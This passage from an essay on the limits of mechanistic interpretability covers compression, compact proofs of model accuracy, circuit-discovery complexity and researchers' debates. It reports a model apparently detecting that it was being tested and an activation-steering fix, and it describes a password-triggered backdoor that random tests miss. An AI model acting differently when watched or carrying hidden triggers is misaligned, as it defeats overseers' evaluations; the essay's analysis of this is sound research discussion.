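| Stored facts | Very long | One or a few entries |
| Many weak cues | Long | Hundreds or thousands of cues, with their strengths |

An index makes stored facts easy to look up, however long the list. It helps much less with the cues that Llama3-8B uses to compute 226 − 68, because the reader still has to add up all the relevant cues after finding them. An explanation of a network full of heuristics could therefore be harder for people to use than a far longer list of facts.

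### Exceptions and precision

An explanation can also be shorter if we allow it to be wrong on some inputs. Let *K*_ε(*f*) be the length of the shortest program that agrees with the network on all but a fraction ε of inputs. This length shrinks as ε grows, so the ceiling depends on how much error we allow.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that compression loses the edge cases, and that risks often arise there. Covering them can take a much longer explanation. In an invented example, a one-page rule covers 90 percent of inputs, and a million kinds of exception make up the other 10 percent, with frequencies that fall off as in Feldman's long-tailed example. Listing the 1,000 most common exceptions raises coverage to about 95 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes about 240,000 exceptions, and reaching 100 percent takes all one million.

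How far along this curve people need to go depends on their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that steering a model may require a less precise explanation than guaranteeing the safety of a critical system. They add that how to measure precision also depends on the purpose. If ε counts all errors equally, an explanation can score 99 percent while missing every dangerous case.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would give up on the low-level account and work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict weather without tracing molecules. They favor representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. This may well be the better way to control a model, but it doesn't solve the problem of edge cases, because a pattern for honesty that works on typical prompts may fail on a strange one.

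### Proofs that use an explanation

A faithful explanation of how a model works should make it easier to prove that the model performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer had one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights, and its task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

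Their method takes only two sentences to describe. The head attends more to larger numbers. It copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. If the four numbers are 50, 48 and two much smaller ones, 50 gets about 92 percent of the attention. The copying fails only for numbers below about 7, and only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

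To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that take a model's weights and compute a figure that its accuracy can't fall below. Instead of fixing the unexplained parts at their average values, as in many ablations, a proof has to set them to whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations it took. These are four of them:

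| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check the largest number against one other at a time | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of the attention head, with a refinement | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the refinement | 2 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses only a little knowledge of the model. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model gives the right answer when the largest number appears with each smaller number separately, it also gives the right answer when they all appear together. The program then needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Checking fewer inputs and reusing some intermediate results make the proof about four million times shorter than trying every input.

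The shorter proofs treat parts of the model separately and add up their worst cases:

min [*g*(*x*, *y*) + *h*(*y*, *z*)] ≥ min *g*(*x*, *y*) + min *h*(*y*, *z*)

The right-hand side can be far too pessimistic. One part might do the most harm when *y* is 3 and the other when *y* is 40, but *y* can't be both at once. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation that some parts hardly change with one of the numbers, so they could average over that number, handle the average together with the other part, and apply the worst case only to the small remainder. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof.

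More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends the method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, and cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses it.

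The gap between 70.2 and 99.9 percent matters most for how far interpretability can go. The two-sentence explanation is correct, but it doesn't explain why the small leftover parts so rarely combine to produce a wrong answer. If 100 parts each add an error of size 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 10. But someone who can't rule out that the errors all point the same way has to allow for a total of 100. When the researchers simplified several of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

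Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, some behavior would have a short explanation but no short proof that the explanation is correct. This limit doesn't depend on interpolation, since it appeared in a model that follows a readable rule. It would probably be worse in a model with dozens of layers, where errors have more chances to combine. The researchers suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would make explanations easier to support but less certain.

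### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect match between explanation and network may not single out one explanation. Take again the pair of neurons that compares two digits, *u* and *v*, each 0 or 1:

ReLU(*u* − *v*) + ReLU(*v* − *u*)

These neurons can be explained as logic or as geometry. In the logical account, the first neuron detects "*u* is on and *v* is off", the second detects the reverse, and their sum indicates whether either is true. In the geometric account, the sum is the distance between *u* and *v*. Both accounts give the right activations for all four inputs, and they give the same predictions when someone patches in an activation from another of those inputs. Their predictions would differ only on an input such as 0.5, which the network never receives.

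This kind of ambiguity, which Sun and Toneva's paper also discusses, is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network has a unique ideal explanation. They define a faithful explanation as one that matches the network's activations at every layer, and both accounts in the example meet that definition.

Having several adequate explanations is less of a problem when the goal is a compact one, because someone who only wants to predict and control the network can use the shortest. But two explanations may make the same predictions for everything researchers have tested and different predictions about what the network will do next. The shorter one isn't necessarily right, so researchers need to test new inputs for which the predictions differ.

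### Finding the smallest circuit

A short explanation may also exist without anyone being able to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with the size of the network. They considered networks made only of MLP layers and treated a circuit as a set of neurons. One problem they studied is to find, for a given network *M*, input *x* and limit *u*, a circuit *C* of at most *u* neurons that gives *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*) on its own.

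Finding the smallest circuit in a network with 100 neurons means searching about 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons. Researchers proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method always solves it quickly. It remains hard even when the network is shallow. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

This is the *local* version of the problem, where the circuit has to match the network on one known input. The *global* version, where it has to match on every possible input, is even harder. Anyone can check a proposed local circuit by running it once, but checking a global circuit with 100 binary inputs by trying every combination would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere, as some of Drori's pruned circuits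 did.

It is easy to find a circuit if it only has to give the right answer and contain at least one neuron it can't do without. We can switch off neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then restore the last one. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the resulting circuit may still contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods mostly solve this easier problem, which would explain why they often return circuits that are larger than necessary.

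These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes small circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers can also translate local problems into a standard logic problem, which programs often solve well in practice even though it too is NP-complete. A circuit that is hard to find may still be easy to understand. The proofs limit how reliably researchers can find the shortest explanation, but not how short it can be.

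### Explaining only what a question needs

People rarely need to explain a whole model. An engineer who wants to know why a model wrote an insecure line of code needs to understand only the parts that produced that line. The natural reply to the compression argument is that an explanation of those parts may be short even if an explanation of the whole model would be enormous.

A commenter on Leo Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* rejects the idea that one person could hold all the detail of a model in mind. A weaker aim is for a person to be able to answer any particular question, given plenty of time, by taking in only the relevant detail. But the commenter argues that to do this perfectly, the person would have to show that there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer", and so would have to consider the detail they had hoped to leave out.

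A weaker goal is good evidence without proof. The commenter is less hopeful about this than before, citing self-repair, in which backup parts compensate for disabled ones, and negative heads, which push against the answer the rest of the model favors. Both make it risky to study a few parts and assume the others don't matter.

The strength of this objection depends on the question. To explain one past answer, a researcher can keep the parts named in the explanation running, hold all the others fixed, and check whether the model still gives the same answer. The circuit might still use a different method from the full model, but the researcher has only one input to investigate and can examine it as closely as they like. A question such as "will this model ever insert a security hole on purpose?" covers all inputs, so hidden structure could change the answer.

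Testing gives limited help with the second kind of question. If a model passes 10,000 random tests, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar inputs. Over a billion uses, that still allows up to 300,000 failures. If the bad behavior depends on a specific ten-token password, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible passwords, and random tests will almost certainly never find the right one. Someone who understood the mechanism might notice the part that checks for the password, but only if they had looked in the right place.

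Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether all the relevant data could divide into small regions that each have an explanation, with no explanation for the whole. ReLU networks fit this description in one sense, because they apply a separate linear formula in each region. But the odd-or-even network also has a short rule that covers all its regions. So we can't infer from many successful local explanations whether a short global one exists.

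### Full understanding or useful parts

Gao, whose team trained the weight-sparse models, still thinks researchers should aim for full understanding. Gao compares this to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of adding print statements one at a time and guessing from their output. A programmer with a debugger often discovers that several assumptions were wrong at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks a method people understand is more likely to keep working on it, or at least to give warning before it fails.

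In the same post, Gao concedes that complete understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a large bet with a large payoff. Every existing method scores zero on the most demanding tests, so researchers measure progress with weaker ones. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might learn enough from it to attempt GPT-2.

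Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved away from attempts at near-complete reverse engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet for misaligned behavior and found none, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests. In Nanda's view, this very simple method worked where those attempts had contributed nothing useful.

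Nanda draws a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders. His team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations, and learned little. When the team started using them for practical tasks, it found they are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about what a model is doing. Simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Nanda now wants every project to include an early practical test.

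These examples show that people can do valuable work without a compact explanation, but they don't rule one out. Researchers who subtract a direction also don't learn what else the subtraction changed. To trust the results of a safety test, they need to know whether the model now behaves as it would with a real user, not just that its behavior changed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott treat the field's record as evidence that researchers can't fully understand neural networks. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. This is good evidence that the explanation was incomplete, but weaker evidence of a limit on what interpretability can explain, because better tools might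 have found the missing parts.

### Unfamiliar concepts and mixed mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism depends on whether people can understand the concepts a model uses, not on the length of the explanation. A model may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, might be impossible to translate into human terms. They hope that few alien concepts matter to a model's behavior. They describe weak optimism, the view that people can understand most of what matters, as essential to the field, and say that a convincing argument against it should make researchers reconsider their work.

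Description length shows what difference concepts make. If *K*_M is the length of an explanation in the model's concepts and *K*_H its length in human ones, then

*K*_H ≤ *K*_M + length of a dictionary

where the dictionary defines each of the model's concepts in human terms. A learner pays for the dictionary once, and explanations that use the new concepts can then be short. Chess players learn terms such as "pin" and "fork" in this way. For a truly alien concept, the dictionary entry might be too long to learn, even if the explanation that uses it is one line.

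Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz are more hopeful about explaining individual mechanisms than about explaining the behavior of whole models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they argue that models can learn concepts, facts and principles in forms that researchers can recognize. But they describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that run in parallel with little central control. The model's output depends on their combined effect, and a poor mechanism can override a good one.

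In one of their examples, researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of a syllogism, in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid syllogism with absurd premises, such as that all apples are vegetations, because other mechanisms respond to the syllogism's content. Someone who correctly understood the logic circuit but didn't know about the other mechanisms would predict the wrong answer.

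The mixture can also change with the situation. A small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and editing this representation changes which moves the model treats as legal. But the model seems to rely on the representation less near the end of a game. The researchers who found this suggested that simpler heuristics need less computation as the board fills up.

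Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's general success can't justify trusting it as people would trust someone who reasons from a few principles. The practical problem for compact explanations is finding out which mechanism determines the output. The explanation could stay short if one short rule decided that, such as "use the board until about ten squares are left". But it could be long, even with simple mechanisms, if each mechanism's influence varied with small details of the input.

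### Who understands an automated explanation

AI systems can already name and group features, and may eventually do most interpretability work. A third commenter on Gao's post gives this as one reason to keep trying for full understanding. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, and propose guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

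Automation makes it faster to find and search explanations. A system that reads a million words a minute could get through 600 million words in ten hours. But automation can't shorten the shortest complete explanation, because its length, *K*(*f*), doesn't depend on who looks for it. An AI searching for the smallest circuit also faces the same worst case as a human.

Suppose such a system reads everything and reports that a model wrote an insecure line because it copied an outdated example from the prompt. An engineer can understand this and check it by changing the example, but can't check the further claim that nothing else in the model would cause the same mistake, and has to trust the system. The first commenter's definition of full understanding rules out this reliance on trust, since it requires a person who can answer questions without simply delegating them to another system.

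Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines an argument that a certain program always gives a valid lower limit on accuracy, whatever the weights, with a record of running that program on a particular model. A person can read the argument and leave the millions of operations to a computer, and so have good reason to trust the result without following every step.

People's understanding of the model still depends on which proof they read. An exhaustive proof, which checks every input, gives the strongest guarantee but doesn't explain how the model works. The short proofs give a weaker guarantee, but someone who follows them learns that the model attends to large numbers and copies them. An AI that wrote only exhaustive proofs could make models safer to use without helping people understand them.

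We could test which of these an automated system achieves by having people study its explanation of a model, then predict what the model does on new inputs without the system's help. If they did much better than people who had only seen examples of the model's behavior, the system would have increased how much people can understand. If they did well only while they could keep asking the system, they would be relying on it rather than understanding the model themselves, and they would have a second model to check.
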